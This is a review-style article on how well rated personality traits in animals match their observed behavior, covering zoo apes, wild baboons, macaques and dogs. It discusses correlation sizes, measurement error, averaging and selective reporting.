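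The 76 measures of behavior were fairly stable between the two periods of testing, with an average correlation of 0.78. Combining them into 19 trait scores left the average almost unchanged, at 0.77, but raised the lowest correlation from 0.03 to 0.29.

Uher and Asendorpf do not report how well the ratings matched a single test on a single day, so their results cannot show how much averaging raised the correlations overall. They do show that averaging could lower a correlation for arousability, the tendency to get excited. The combined score for this trait included behavior just before feeding and behavior in strange situations, such as when a foreign news program suddenly started playing. This score correlated at only 0.28 with the keepers' ratings of described behavior, while behavior before feeding alone correlated at 0.60 and behavior in strange situations alone at −0.22. Both descriptions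 the keepers rated were only about feeding time, so adding the strange situations weakened the correlation.

The adjective "excitable" showed the opposite pattern. It correlated at 0.07 with excitement before feeding and at 0.42 with excitement in strange situations, although the second correlation fell short of the usual significance threshold. The keepers were given no definition of the word, and they seem to have used it for apes that were easily upset by something odd, not for those that got excited before feeding. The rating's apparent accuracy therefore depended on which situation was tested.

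### Boldness in wild baboons

Carter and colleagues compared ratings of one trait, boldness, with experiments on wild chacma baboons in Namibia. Seven observers who had followed two troops for at least three months rated 58 baboons from −2 (shy, retreats readily) to 2 (bold and assured). Four to seven observers rated each baboon, and the reliability of their combined ratings was 0.80.

For the experiment, Carter and colleagues waited until a baboon was walking between feeding places with no other baboon within 25 meters. They then presented it with a strange food, either an egg-shaped bread roll or a hard-boiled egg, often dyed red or green. None of the raters saw these tests. The researchers filmed the tests but do not say whether the person who took measurements from the films knew the ratings.

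A principal components analysis of five measurements produced two independent components. One mainly reflected how long a baboon inspected and handled the food, and the other how quickly the baboon approached and first touched it. Ratings of boldness correlated at 0.56 with the component for inspection and handling, but did not correlate significantly with the component for a quick approach. The sample included juveniles, but the relationship with inspection and handling remained strong when the analysis allowed for age.

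Carter and colleagues find it unsurprising that boldness ratings predicted only one of the two components, because the components are uncorrelated by construction. But two uncorrelated measures can both correlate with a third, so the ratings could have predicted both. Their failure to predict approach time is informative, since people would ordinarily expect a bold animal to approach sooner. Researchers often measure boldness by the time an animal takes to approach a new object. If Carter and colleagues had recorded only that, they would probably have concluded that the observers could not judge boldness.

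Their successful measure also closely resembles one that Uher and Asendorpf used for curiosity. In Leipzig, the time an ape spent exploring oddly colored food counted toward its curiosity score. The adjective "curious" correlated with that score at 0.55, almost the same as the figure for "bold" in baboons. Researchers therefore cannot tell which trait a test measures from its label alone. The observers in Namibia may have been partly rating curiosity, or handling strange food may require both traits.

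Carter and colleagues compare their 0.56 with the 0.56 in the ape study, and take the match as a sign that ratings and experiments measure the same thing. But the ape study's 0.56 is its average for descriptions of behavior across 17 traits. The baboon observers rated an adjective with a short definition, which is closer to the ape study's adjectives, and those averaged 0.35. The baboon result is higher than that average and comes from a larger sample.

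In a later study of wild chacma baboons, published in 2012, the same four researchers compared two tests that were both meant to measure boldness. The baboons' reactions to something new were only weakly related to their reactions to a stuffed snake, so the tests probably measured different traits, and a single rating of boldness would be unlikely to match both well.

### Studies since 2020

Recent research on common marmosets, small South American monkeys, has measured personality with ratings, coded behavior and tests, but often in separate studies. *Linking personality traits and reproductive success in common marmoset (Callithrix jacchus)* (2022) used ratings of 51 marmosets on 59 traits, with two raters per animal. *Age, but not hand preference, is related to personality traits* (2022) is based on the everyday behavior of 33 marmosets, each coded for seven to ten hours. *Temporal consistency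 and ecological validity of personality structure in common marmosets* (Šlipogor, Massen and colleagues, 2021) used a series of tests to examine whether personality stays the same over several years and whether the dimensions found in the laboratory also appear in the wild. A trait called boldness or sociability in one of these studies could be different from the trait with the same name in another, even if each method works well. Using all three methods on the same marmosets would show how closely traits with the same name match.

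Small samples still limit what comparisons between personality ratings and behavior can show in chimpanzees. *Personality, cognition and behavior in chimpanzees* (2020) reports good agreement among raters of 14 animals at a Spanish sanctuary, with an average reliability of 0.77 for their combined ratings. But with so few animals, a correlation between ratings and behavior would have to exceed about 0.53 to be distinguishable from chance.

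*Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success* (2023) used the unusually long record of chimpanzees at Gombe National Park in Tanzania to test whether the rated personality of wild males was related to the rank they reached and the number of offspring they fathered over their lives. Rank and offspring are life outcomes more than behavior, but rank depends directly on how males treat one another. The paper also cites six publications in which chimpanzee ratings predicted behavior measured later, and concludes that ratings of primates are reliable and valid. Uher and Visalberghi would dispute that the ratings are valid, because their capuchin raters saw sex differences that the coded behavior did not support.

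### Traits that match and traits that do not

Dominance and confidence match behavior most consistently. Confident rhesus males were more aggressive, confident langurs displaced others, dominant chimpanzees displayed more, and apes whose keepers rated them dominant did better in the contest for a banana. This behavior is easy to see and often has a clear winner, which probably also explains why raters agree so well on these traits. The main doubt is whether raters judge the individual or merely know its rank. The banana test partly addresses this doubt because it was a new contest that most of the keepers did not watch. But a keeper who knew only the apes' ranks could still have predicted many of the winners.

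Ratings of activity and playfulness also match behavior fairly well, with correlations of 0.58 for activity in the apes and 0.52 between Extraversion and play in the chimpanzees. Ratings of curiosity matched behavior in the apes, where researchers tested it directly with new food and objects. In the Texas chimpanzees, ratings of Openness, which included "curious" and "inventive", correlated more weakly with play (0.29). Freeman and colleagues suggest that problem-solving tasks would test Openness better than watching the animals in their groups.

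The results for sociability and friendliness conflict. Capitanio's rhesus males that were rated sociable had more friendly interactions, and sociability ratings in brown capuchins predicted how much time the monkeys spent close to others more than a year later. But langurs and chimpanzees rated as extraverted did not spend more time near others, and ratings of "friendly" were unrelated to grooming or contact in the Leipzig apes. This may be partly because time near others also depends on what the other animals do. They may move away from a monkey that wants company, or stay close to a high-ranking one that doesn't seek it.

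Ratings of fear and anxiety match behavior least well. Ratings on "anxious" correlated at 0.12 with the apes' behavior, and the chimpanzees' fear grimaces were unrelated to their Dominance scores, although ratings on "fearful" and "timid" lowered those scores the most. Anxiety was also one of the traits for which capuchin ratings and test results disagreed on sex differences. Captive animals may seldom have reason to show fear, which gives raters and observers little evidence of it. Yet when the Leipzig keepers rated descriptions of fearful behavior instead of the word "anxious", their ratings correlated at 0.69 with the coded behavior, which shows that they had noticed it. Asking about specific acts helped much less with vigilance, for which the correlation was only 0.33.

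## Dogs

Pet dogs are easy to recruit, and most live with someone who sees them every day, so research on them avoids two problems that limited the zoo and primate studies. But each dog usually has a different rater, as many of the rhinoceroses did. One owner may call her dog lively because it is livelier than her last one, while another who has only known terriers calls an equally lively dog calm. Differences like this add random error, so owners look less accurate than they would if they all judged by the same standard.

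### Owners' ratings and a session in the park

Gosling, Kwan and John published the best-known test of owners' ratings, *A Dog's Got Personality*, in 2003. According to a statement from the University of Texas at Austin, they recruited 78 dogs and their owners at a dog park. The owners rated their dogs on a Big Five questionnaire adapted for dogs, which covered energy (the canine version of extraversion), affection (agreeableness), emotional reactivity (neuroticism) and intelligence (openness).

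Weeks later, each dog did a series of set tasks in a park enclosure. Three observers who had never met the dog watched and rated its behavior.

| Trait | Correlation between owners' and observers' ratings |
|---|---|
| Extraversion (energy) | 0.32 |
| Agreeableness (affection) | 0.33 |
| Neuroticism (emotional reactivity) | 0.21 |
| Openness (intelligence) | 0.23 |

The average correlation is 0.27, slightly above the 0.22 for people that Gosling, Kwan and John used as a benchmark. The individual correlations are imprecise. If all 78 dogs took part in the session, the true correlation for extraversion could be from about 0.1 to 0.5, and the correlation for neuroticism falls just short of the usual significance threshold.

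Owners may rate a dog they adore high on every good trait, and observers may do the same with a dog they find charming. Their ratings of affection would then correlate even if nobody could tell an affectionate dog from an energetic one. To check this, Gosling, Kwan and John calculated partial correlations, correlating the ratings of each trait after subtracting the influence of the other traits. These averaged 0.26, so a general good impression explains almost none of the agreement.

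### The photograph control

Owners and observers could also agree because both could see what the dog looked like and shared a stereotype, such as that small dogs are nervous.

To measure this influence, Gosling, Kwan and John showed photographs of the dogs to new judges and asked them to rate the dogs' personalities. These judges had only the picture to go on. Their ratings therefore reflect what people assume about a dog of that breed, size and appearance. The researchers then recalculated the correlation between owners and observers, this time controlling for the ratings from photographs. With one control, the formula for a partial correlation is:

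$$r_{OB \cdot P} = \frac{r_{OB} - r_{OP}\, r_{BP}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{OP}^2)(1 - r_{BP}^2)}}$$

*O* stands for the owners' ratings, *B* for the observers' ratings of behavior and *P* for the ratings from photographs. The average correlation between owners and observers only dropped from 0.27 to 0.26, as it would if the photograph ratings correlated at about 0.1 with each of the other two sets of ratings. If appearance had strongly influenced both groups, so that those correlations were 0.5, the average would have dropped to about 0.03.

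This rules out the explanation that owners and observers agreed mainly because they shared stereotypes about how dogs look. But the control depends on the quality of the photograph ratings. If the new judges rated inconsistently, or couldn't identify a dog's breed when its owner could, subtracting their ratings would remove only some of the stereotypes' effect.

A photograph also cannot control for what the owners did during the session, when they took part in the tasks and walked with the observers. An owner who thinks her dog is nervous may keep it close and talk to it soothingly, which could make it more nervous. She may also tell the observers that it had a bad start in life. Either would raise the correlation even if she had misjudged the dog.

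Gosling, Kwan and John also acknowledge that their observers rated behavior rather than counting it. Their results show that strangers who watch a dog for one session form an impression somewhat like its owner's, but not which acts the owner could have predicted.

### Ratings and codes from the same session

McGarrity, Sinn and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing the predictive validity of behavioral codings and behavioral ratings*, compared observers' ratings with coded behavior in 52 young dogs that the US Transportation Security Administration was raising to detect explosives. At three, six, nine and twelve months, a test leader walked each dog through a busy place, such as a woodworking shop or an airport, and also had it chase and search for a scented towel in a field. Staff rated the dog immediately after each test. Other people later coded its behavior from video, including how often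 it froze and how long it held on in a tug-of-war.

The staff's behavior ratings describe the same sessions as the codes, so they should correlate more strongly with the codes than owners' ratings, which are based on other occasions. For the walk, the staff's ratings formed a single score, which correlated at 0.77 with coded confidence and 0.34 with exploration. It was not significantly related to coded anxiety (−0.26) or excitability (0.13). For the search test, the five correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.57.

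The figure for confidence is the highest partly because the staff and the coders defined the trait similarly. The staff's instructions listed freezing and avoidance as signs of fear, and the coders' score included freezing and circling away from an object. The coders' anxiety score, by contrast, consisted of crouching and startling, which the staff either missed or gave little weight.

McGarrity and colleagues also tested which method better predicted whether trainers would accept a dog at 12 months. They found no difference, and both methods classified 85 to 88 percent of the dogs correctly. But the trainers accepted 43 of the 52 dogs, so guessing "accepted" every time would have been right for 83 percent of them. The best statistical model classified only three more dogs correctly than that guess, which is too few to show that either method predicts acceptance well.

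The coded scores also changed a good deal between ages. On average, lasting differences between dogs accounted for 15 percent of the variation in coded scores and 31 percent of the variation in the staff's ratings, although the difference between the methods was not quite significant. By the same reasoning as for the wild hyenas' boldness, even a perfect rating of a dog's lasting character could correlate at no more than about 0.39 with a typical coded score from one session.

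### When owners' scores match coded acts

Kubinyi, Gosling and Miklósi (2015), in *A comparison of rating and coding behavioural traits in dogs*, compared owners' questionnaires with observers' ratings and coded behavior. They studied 56 Belgian shepherds, using a single breed so that expectations about different breeds could not affect the results. Owners answered 13 questions about activity-impulsivity and inattention. The dogs then went through eight short tests. For example, a stranger pretended to take a saliva sample, and the owner tried to put boots on the dog's front paws. People who didn't know the dogs watched videos of the tests. Some rated each dog from 1 to 5 on the two traits, and others coded 17 measures of behavior.

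The owners' scores correlated with the strangers' ratings at 0.42 for activity-impulsivity and 0.31 for inattention. Owners' scores for one trait were unrelated to strangers' ratings of the other. But the owners' scores did not correlate significantly with any of the 17 codes. The highest correlation was 0.24, with how long a dog moved its forelegs while tethered away from its owner.

Kubinyi and colleagues suggest that ratings capture broad traits that codes easily miss. They also say that their codes were not suited to reflecting the owners' assessments, which probably explains more. The 11 codes for activity-impulsivity had an internal consistency of 0.19, which implies that pairs of them correlated at only about 0.02 on average, so they cannot all have measured one trait. The tests also left out much of what the questionnaire covered. Its first item on activity was whether the dog leaves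 its place when it should stay, but none of the eight tests required a dog to stay.

A later study at the same university in Budapest did include such a test. In *Towards an Objective Measurement Tool for ADHD-like Traits in Family Dogs*, Csibra, Reicher and colleagues (2024) designed four tests to match three questionnaire scales and coded one behavior in each test. Owners rated 59 dogs, and trainers also rated the 38 they worked with.

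| Rated trait | Coded behavior | Owners, all dogs | Owners, dogs with a trainer's rating | Trainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperactivity | Times the dog left a sitting position in one minute | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Impulsivity | Time spent moving while a toy dog was in the room | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Hyperactivity | Time spent moving on a leash in two minutes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Inattention | Time spent looking at an experimenter handling containers | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.42 |

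All the correlations are significant and in the expected direction. The strongest is for sitting still, the situation missing from the 2015 tests. Better-trained dogs left their position less often, but the correlation with owners' ratings was still 0.58 after the researchers controlled for training. The measures were also fairly stable. When 34 of the dogs repeated the tests about ten months later, consistency ranged from 0.58 for attention to 0.84 for movement near the toy dog.

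The correlations would probably be lower in an ordinary group of pets, because Csibra and colleagues chose dogs partly by their questionnaire scores and made a special effort to include very high scorers. Extreme dogs are easier for both owners and tests to tell apart from the rest, so including many of them raises the correlation. The owners also held the leash during the tests and gave the commands in the sitting test. Csibra and colleagues don't mention whether the people who coded the videos knew the dogs' scores, although counting how often a dog gets up takes little judgment.

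The trainers' ratings matched movement on the leash better than the owners' ratings did (0.57 against 0.33 for the same dogs). Csibra and colleagues think trainers can better judge what counts as excessive activity because they know more dogs. That is plausible, but with 38 dogs the difference may be due to chance, and the trainers' ratings matched behavior no better than the owners' in the sitting test.

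### Fear and aggression

*Comparison of Canine Behaviour Scored Using a Shelter Behaviour Assessment* (Clay, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) examined whether owners' ratings still match their dogs' behavior when the owners are out of the room. The researchers recruited 107 pet dogs whose owners had completed the C-BARQ, a widely used questionnaire of about 100 questions on how a dog behaves in everyday situations. One or two weeks later, the owners brought the dogs to an animal shelter in Queensland and waited in another area while a researcher gave the dogs nine tests. These included play and encounters with a stranger, a doll resembling a toddler, and another dog.

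Owners' reports matched behavior best for fear. Dogs that showed more fear in the tests had owners who reported more fear of strangers (*r* = 0.34) and of things such as noises or unfamiliar objects (0.36). In the play test alone, the correlation with reported fear of strangers was 0.45. Dogs whose owners reported less fear of strangers also acted friendlier (−0.32). In primates, by contrast, ratings of fear and anxiety matched behavior worst. The C-BARQ asks how a dog reacts in particular situations, much like the descriptions that worked better than the word "anxious" for the Leipzig apes.

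Owners' ratings of aggression toward other dogs did not match behavior in the tests, even though 60 percent of owners reported some aggression toward unfamiliar dogs and one of the tests introduced another dog. A dog may threaten another dog on its own street but do nothing in a strange room without its owner. Overall, the dogs spent only 2.5 percent of the assessment in behavior that the researchers classed as aggressive. Ratings of trainability, chasing and problems when left alone did not match behavior either.

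That classification was also rather loose, because many of the 48 acts and postures that Clay and colleagues coded counted toward more than one of their five categories. Licking the lips added to the scores for fear, anxiety and aggression, while a high tail added to anxiety, arousal and aggression. Combining codes this way makes the measure of aggression imprecise, even if each code is precise. The lead researcher both ran the tests and scored them, and the paper does not mention blinding. It also lists only the significant correlations, which range from 0.25 to 0.45 in absolute value, so the average over all the comparisons must be lower.

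Software can record a dog's behavior without relying on the owner's opinion. *Digitally-enhanced dog behavioral testing* (Farhat, Lazebnik and colleagues, 2023), a Belgian study, filmed 53 dogs from above while a stranger sat in the middle of an enclosure, coughed, ran a hand through her hair and crossed her legs. A program tracked each dog's path and sorted the paths into two groups without using the owners' C-BARQ answers. The groups differed significantly in how much fear of strangers the owners had reported.

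This is encouraging but weak evidence. Farhat and colleagues compared the groups on eight C-BARQ scales, and if those comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be about one in three. They also excluded the three dogs that experts scored as avoiding or fleeing from the stranger, because three were too few to analyze as a category. Fear ratings should have been most informative for these dogs.

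Researchers sometimes call a questionnaire "validated" without comparing it with behavior. *Validation of the shortened version of the Canine Behavioral Assessment and Research* (2024) compared 435 owners' answers to a 42-item version of the C-BARQ with their answers to the long version. This shows how well the short version can replace the long one, but not whether either predicts a dog's behavior.

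### How well tests agree with each other

When an owner's rating of a dog does not match the dog's behavior in a test, the test may be flawed. In *Development of a Spatial Discount Task to Measure Impulsive Choices in Dogs* (2019), for example, dogs chose between a larger amount of food and a smaller amount that the researchers placed closer and closer to them. An impulsive dog should take the smaller, nearer amount more readily, but the dogs' choices did not correlate with the scores their owners gave them on the Dog Impulsivity Assessment Scale, a questionnaire.

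The scores did correlate (0.42) with the number of training trials a dog needed to learn to choose the larger of two amounts of food at the same distance. Perhaps impulsive dogs rush to either dish before comparing them. But the researchers designed the later choices, not the training, to measure impulsivity, so this explanation needs a new test. *Comparison of behavioural tendencies between “dangerous dogs” and other domestic dog breeds* (2022) cites two earlier studies in which the same questionnaire did correlate with impulsive choices. One of them also used distance to the food, so small changes in procedure may determine whether owners' ratings appear accurate.

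Comparing two tests shows how much agreement one can reasonably expect. Kenth Svartberg, of the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, analyzed 1,078 dogs that had taken two standardized personality tests. The correlations were between 0.47 and 0.59 for four pairs of corresponding traits, but only 0.25 for aggressiveness. Owners' ratings that correlate at about 0.4 with a test therefore agree with it only somewhat less than a second test would, even though the second test also uses trained staff and standard situations.

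### Tests and everyday behavior

Owners see their dogs mainly in everyday life, so a test is a fair check on the owners' ratings only if dogs behave in it roughly as they do elsewhere. *Personality traits in free-ranging dogs* (Blenkuš, Range and colleagues, 2025) compared behavior in tests with natural behavior in 201 free-roaming dogs around fishing villages in Morocco. Nobody rated the dogs' personalities, so the study provides no evidence on whether ratings match behavior.

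For up to six months before a dog's test, observers recorded where they saw it and whether it was near people or other dogs. In the test, an unfamiliar woman approached the dog in stages, and the researchers then showed it a toy dog and a large foil balloon on a remote-controlled car. The dog could leave at any time.

Dogs that showed more interest in the woman had more often been near people. Dogs that reacted more to the balloon had ranged more widely, although this relationship was weaker and based on 126 dogs. But interest in the toy dog did not predict how often a dog was near other dogs. Dogs that first reacted to the toy with fear had spent more time near other dogs than those that approached it in a friendly way. Blenkuš and colleagues suggest that dogs in large packs may be used to company but not to meeting a strange dog alone. They could not test this explanation because their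 records did not distinguish familiar dogs from strangers.

Aggression was too rare for a full analysis. Twenty dogs were aggressive in the tests and 33 during the everyday observations, but only six were aggressive in both, compared with about three expected by chance. The tests therefore missed 27 of the 33 dogs that observers had seen being aggressive. A villager who knew one of those 27 dogs and rated it as aggressive would have been right, but the rating would have looked like a mistake when compared with the test.

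## How strong the link usually is, and what sets its size

Reviewers of animal research mostly agree that trait ratings match behavior to some extent, but none appears to have calculated an average correlation. Gosling (2001) surveyed the literature broadly in *From mice to men* and concluded that ratings "show some validity". Gosling and Vazire (2002) went further in *Are we barking up the right tree*, arguing that ratings predict behavior and do not merely reflect what observers project onto animals. Freeman and Gosling (2010) were similarly favorable about primate ratings.

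Two meta-analyses, which combine many studies into one estimate, address related questions, but neither compared ratings with behavior. Bell and two colleagues (2009) combined 114 studies that had measured the same behavior in the same animals more than once. Average repeatability, the share of variation due to lasting differences between individuals, was 0.37. Pritchard (2026), in *The state and expectations of interrater reliability in nonhuman personality research*, pooled 34 primate studies to estimate how well raters agree. Murray and Diaz (2025), in *Long-term temporal stability of personality in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, still describe a lack of research on whether ratings and coded behavior give similar measures of personality.

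### The range in animal studies

Without a pooled estimate, we have to compare individual studies. Arlet, Sakson-Obada and colleagues (2024), in *Personality traits and their correlation with behavior in the bonnet macaque*, compared ratings of 32 free-ranging female macaques in southern India with how often they performed 35 behaviors. *Personality traits in companion dogs* (2018) compared owners' questionnaires with the dogs' behavior in a filmed test, which observers both coded and rated.

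The table ignores whether a correlation is positive or negative, except for the apes, where a minus sign means that ratings and behavior disagreed.

| Study | Trait ratings compared with | Size of correlation | Correlations included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gosling, Kwan and John, 78 dogs | Behavior ratings | 0.21 to 0.33 | All four traits |
| Kubinyi and colleagues, 56 dogs | Behavior ratings | 0.31 and 0.42 | Both traits |
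| Kubinyi and colleagues, 56 dogs | Behavior codes | 0.24 at most | All 17 codes, none significant |
| Csibra and colleagues, 59 dogs | Behavior codes | 0.37 to 0.62 | All four planned pairs |
| *Personality traits in companion dogs* | Behavior codes | 0.14 to 0.22 | Significant ones for fearfulness and aggression toward people |
| Clay and colleagues, 107 dogs | Behavior codes | 0.25 to 0.45 | Significant ones only |
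| Carlstead and colleagues, 53 rhinoceroses | Behavior codes | 0.26 to 0.39 | 12 of 48, reported as significant |
| Carter and colleagues, 58 baboons | Behavior codes | 0.56 | One of two components, the other not significant |
| Uher and Asendorpf, 20 apes, adjectives | Behavior codes | −0.15 to 0.67 | All 17 traits |
| Uher and Asendorpf, 20 apes, described acts | Behavior codes | 0.28 to 0.76 | All 17 traits |
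| Arlet and colleagues, 32 bonnet macaques | Behavior codes | 0.30 to 0.59 | 54 of 175, reported as significant |

The most informative rows are those in which researchers chose the pairs beforehand and reported every result. Their averages are 0.27 for the dogs in the park, 0.35 for the ape adjectives, 0.47 for the owners in Csibra and colleagues' study and 0.56 for the ape behavior descriptions. The last two are probably inflated, because Csibra and colleagues sought out extreme dogs and the ape descriptions named almost the same acts that the observers coded. A reasonable guess for a broad trait and a sensibly matched behavior is therefore 0.3 to 0.4, though it could easily be lower for anxiety and higher for dominance.

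A correlation of 0.30 is useful but modest. If keepers rate a monkey above the middle of her group for aggression, the chance that she is also above the middle in recorded aggression is about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for a guess. At 0.50, it is 67 percent. (Both figures assume that ratings and behavior follow the usual bell curve.)

Kubinyi and colleagues found that owners' trait ratings matched ratings of behavior in videos better than they matched codes of the same videos, as one might expect, since both kinds of rating involve similar judgments. But a change of person and occasion may affect the correlation more than a change from rating to counting. In *Personality traits in companion dogs*, codes and ratings of the same test correlated at up to 0.64, and 10 of the 12 correlations that the researchers had predicted were significant, but owners' reports of fearfulness correlated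 at only −0.18 with coded sociability and obedience in that test.

### Human benchmarks

Walter Mischel observed in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) that people's scores on personality questionnaires rarely correlate above about 0.30 with behavior measured in some other way. Many readers took this as a ceiling on how far personality can predict behavior, and psychologists have argued about the figure ever since. Richard Nisbett later raised it to 0.40. The 0.22 that Gosling, Kwan and John used as their benchmark for dogs comes from a 1992 study by Paulhus and Bruce of how impressions of personality become more valid as people get to know each other.

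Seymour Epstein challenged the ceiling in 1979, arguing that most studies had measured a single act on a single occasion, which contains a lot of random error. When he averaged people's behavior over more days, the averages became highly stable and could be reliably related to questionnaire scores. Fleeson and Gallagher (2009) combined 15 studies in which people reported several times a day how they were acting. Big Five scores correlated with the average of these reports at 0.42 to 0.56. However, the same people answered the questionnaire and reported their own behavior, so someone who wrongly thinks she is outgoing could raise the correlation by saying so both times.

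Estimates of the usual correlation range from 0.20 to 0.40, but they may not conflict. Some are for acquaintances' impressions and others for questionnaires, and some studies measured behavior once while others averaged it over weeks. The correlation for dogs (0.27) is close to the one for humans (0.22), but the two come from different tasks, so they don't show that people judge dogs as well as they judge people.

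There is reason to expect higher correlations in captive animals than in humans. Uher and Asendorpf mention King and Figueredo's argument that researchers can observe human behavior in only a few areas of life, while raters have seen much more of it. A zoo ape spends its whole day where observers can watch, so keepers and observers see more of the same behavior.

### Random error and averaging

Random error lowers a correlation by an amount one can calculate. If a keeper happens to be in a bad mood when she rates Rosa, or Rosa happens to be ill when the observers come, the rating and the count will differ even if the keeper usually judges her well. Psychologists call the resulting loss attenuation:

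$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of ratings} \times \text{reliability of behavior}}$$

The true correlation here is the one that researchers would find if both measures were free of random error. Suppose it is 0.50. Suppose also that the ratings have a reliability of 0.71, the median for the four hyena raters' averaged scores, and that a single session of watching has a reliability of 0.20. The expected correlation is then:

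$$0.50 \times \sqrt{0.71 \times 0.20} \approx 0.19$$

A researcher who expected something near 0.50 would be disappointed, though the raters had done nothing wrong. More sessions would help, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* equally good measurements, each with reliability *R*:

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

For ten sessions, this is 2 divided by 2.8, or 0.71, so the expected correlation rises to 0.36. The same formula works for raters, and it gives the figure of 0.38 for a single hyena rater. Single raters of primates are about as reliable. *Personality, cognition and behavior in chimpanzees* reports an average of 0.38, and *Personality trait structures across three species of Macaca* (2024) reports 0.34.

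| Sessions averaged | Reliability of behavior | Expected correlation, one rater | Expected correlation, four raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

The true correlation is 0.50 throughout the table, but a study could expect to find a correlation between 0.14 and 0.40, depending on how much watching and rating it included. This covers most of the range that sources cite. Increasing only the amount of watching has diminishing returns. With one rater, even unlimited watching would raise the correlation to only 0.31, because the rater's error remains.

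A reliability of 0.20 for one session is realistic, and may be too high for some behavior. Lasting differences between individuals accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in wild hyenas' boldness toward lions and 15 percent of the variation in the typical coded score of the young detection dogs. Bell's average of 0.37 is higher, but it covers many species and kinds of behavior. Repeatability can also be low because animals change between measurements, which lowers the correlation even when observers make no errors.

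Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities estimates what the correlation would be without random error. In the ape study, the averaged adjective ratings had a mean reliability of 0.83, and the combined behavior scores had one of 0.87. Correcting for both raises the average correlation for adjectives only from 0.35 to about 0.41, so random error explains little of the mismatch between the adjectives and behavior. The keepers' own interpretations of words such as "friendly" probably explain more.

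The correction for attenuation adjusts only for random error, so it doesn't remove the effect of stereotypes that raters and observers share. Averaging across raters doesn't remove it either, because raters with the same stereotype will agree with each other. The Spearman-Brown formula also assumes that every session measures the same thing. The apes' arousability score violated this assumption because it combined feeding time with strange situations.

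Averaging has not always made animals look more consistent. *Personality Consistency in Dogs* (Fratkin, Sinn and colleagues, 2013) combined 31 studies that had tested dogs repeatedly and found an average correlation of 0.43 between tests. Studies that used aggregate measures found no more consistency than those that used single ones, which is surprising if averaging cancels random error. One possible reason is that an aggregate may combine several acts from one session, so a dog that slept badly will behave unusually in all of them. Averaging over days should remove more of this error than averaging over acts on one day. The studies also differed in the dogs' ages, the tests and the time between them, which could hide a benefit of averaging.

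### When a study finds nothing

*Comparison of personality domains derived from personality ratings and behavioral observations* (Katayama, Nakamichi and Yamada, 2026) illustrates how error in the behavior record can make a null result hard to interpret. The study covered 32 adult Japanese macaques at a monkey park in Kyoto. Three researchers who knew the group rated the monkeys on 55 traits. A fourth researcher had watched each monkey for about 6.6 hours over two periods and recorded 20 measures of behavior.

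The ratings formed three dimensions, Dominance, Anxiety and Friendliness. The behavior formed two dimensions, one mainly reflecting time spent with relatives and the other reflecting grooming of unrelated monkeys. Neither behavioral dimension predicted any of the three rated dimensions after Katayama and colleagues controlled for sex, age, rank and number of relatives.

But the behavioral record was too noisy to show many of the expected links. The 20 measures had an average repeatability of 0.16 between the two periods. Attacking and displacing other monkeys should have matched ratings of "aggressive" and "dominant" most closely, but both measures had a repeatability of zero, so Katayama and colleagues dropped them from the comparison. The seven measures they kept averaged 0.29, which the Spearman-Brown formula raises to about 0.45 for both periods together. The 25 traits they kept had an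 average reliability of 0.60. With those figures, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as about 0.26, below the 0.35 that a simple correlation among 32 animals must reach to be significant.

Controlling for rank removed more of the likely match between ratings and behavior. Rank was based on the park staff's knowledge and on records of who threatened, attacked or displaced whom, and it was strongly related to rated Dominance. The dominance ratings therefore did match a summary of behavior. Katayama and colleagues had good reason to control for rank, since they wanted to know whether ratings capture anything more, but their result doesn't show that the ratings were unrelated to what the monkeys did.

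The mismatch with behavior is clearer for friendliness. As with the Leipzig apes, ratings of "friendly", "helpful" and "affectionate" were almost unrelated to grooming or to time spent near relatives, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate relationship with time near relatives.

### Small samples and selective reporting

Random measurement error lowers correlations on average, but selective reporting inflates the published ones. With 34 animals, as in Gosling's hyena colony, a correlation must be above about 0.34 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Suppose many researchers each study 34 animals, and their measures would correlate at 0.25 in an unlimited sample. Only about three in ten will get a significant result, and those results will average about 0.43. A reader who sees only the significant results will think the correlation is much stronger than 0.25.

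The same thing happens within a study that tests many pairs. Among 100 unrelated pairs, about five can be expected to match by chance, and in a small sample those correlations will all look fairly large. The number of chance matches can vary a lot because the tests are not independent. If a playful monkey happens to chase others unusually often, she will probably also threaten and slap more often, producing several false matches at once. Comparing the number of matches found with the number expected by chance is therefore a rougher check than it appears.

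Arlet and colleagues tested five traits against 35 behaviors, or 175 pairs, and marked 54 as significant. They used a one-tailed test, which counts smaller correlations as significant but is appropriate only when the researcher has predicted the direction. But some of the significant correlations ran opposite to what one would expect. More fearful females chased others more, for example, and friendlier ones made more threats. If correlations in either direction could count, chance alone would produce about 17 or 18 significant pairs, twice the nine or so expected when only the predicted direction counts. About 30 of the 54 would pass the usual two-tailed test, for which chance would produce about nine. Some of the correlations are probably real, but the evidence is weaker than 54 significant pairs would suggest.

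In the bonnet macaque study, averaging only the significant correlations considerably overstates the typical link between ratings and behavior. The 54 significant correlations average 0.38 in size. All 140 correlations printed in the paper, which cover the 28 behaviors with at least one significant match, average 0.24. The average for all 175 is almost certainly lower, since the seven omitted behaviors had no significant match with any trait. With 32 animals, chance alone would produce correlations averaging about 0.14 in size.

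A few of the individual correlations are easy to believe. Females rated as playful played more (0.55), although age may explain part of this, because the sample apparently included adolescents, and young females were rated as more playful and presumably play more. Females rated as aggressive slapped (0.40) and pulled at others (0.41) more often, but did not chase them significantly more (0.10). The raters were field assistants who had already spent at least three months collecting behavioral data on the same groups, so this was probably not a blind test.

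Selecting items can also make the ratings look more reliable than they were. The 55 items in the Japanese macaque study had an average reliability of 0.37, while the 25 that Katayama and colleagues kept averaged 0.60. Dropping unreliable items is sensible, but some items will look reliable in one sample by luck, so researchers should expect the items they keep to do a little worse in the next. Pritchard simulated how often different cutoffs admit items on which the animals do not really differ.

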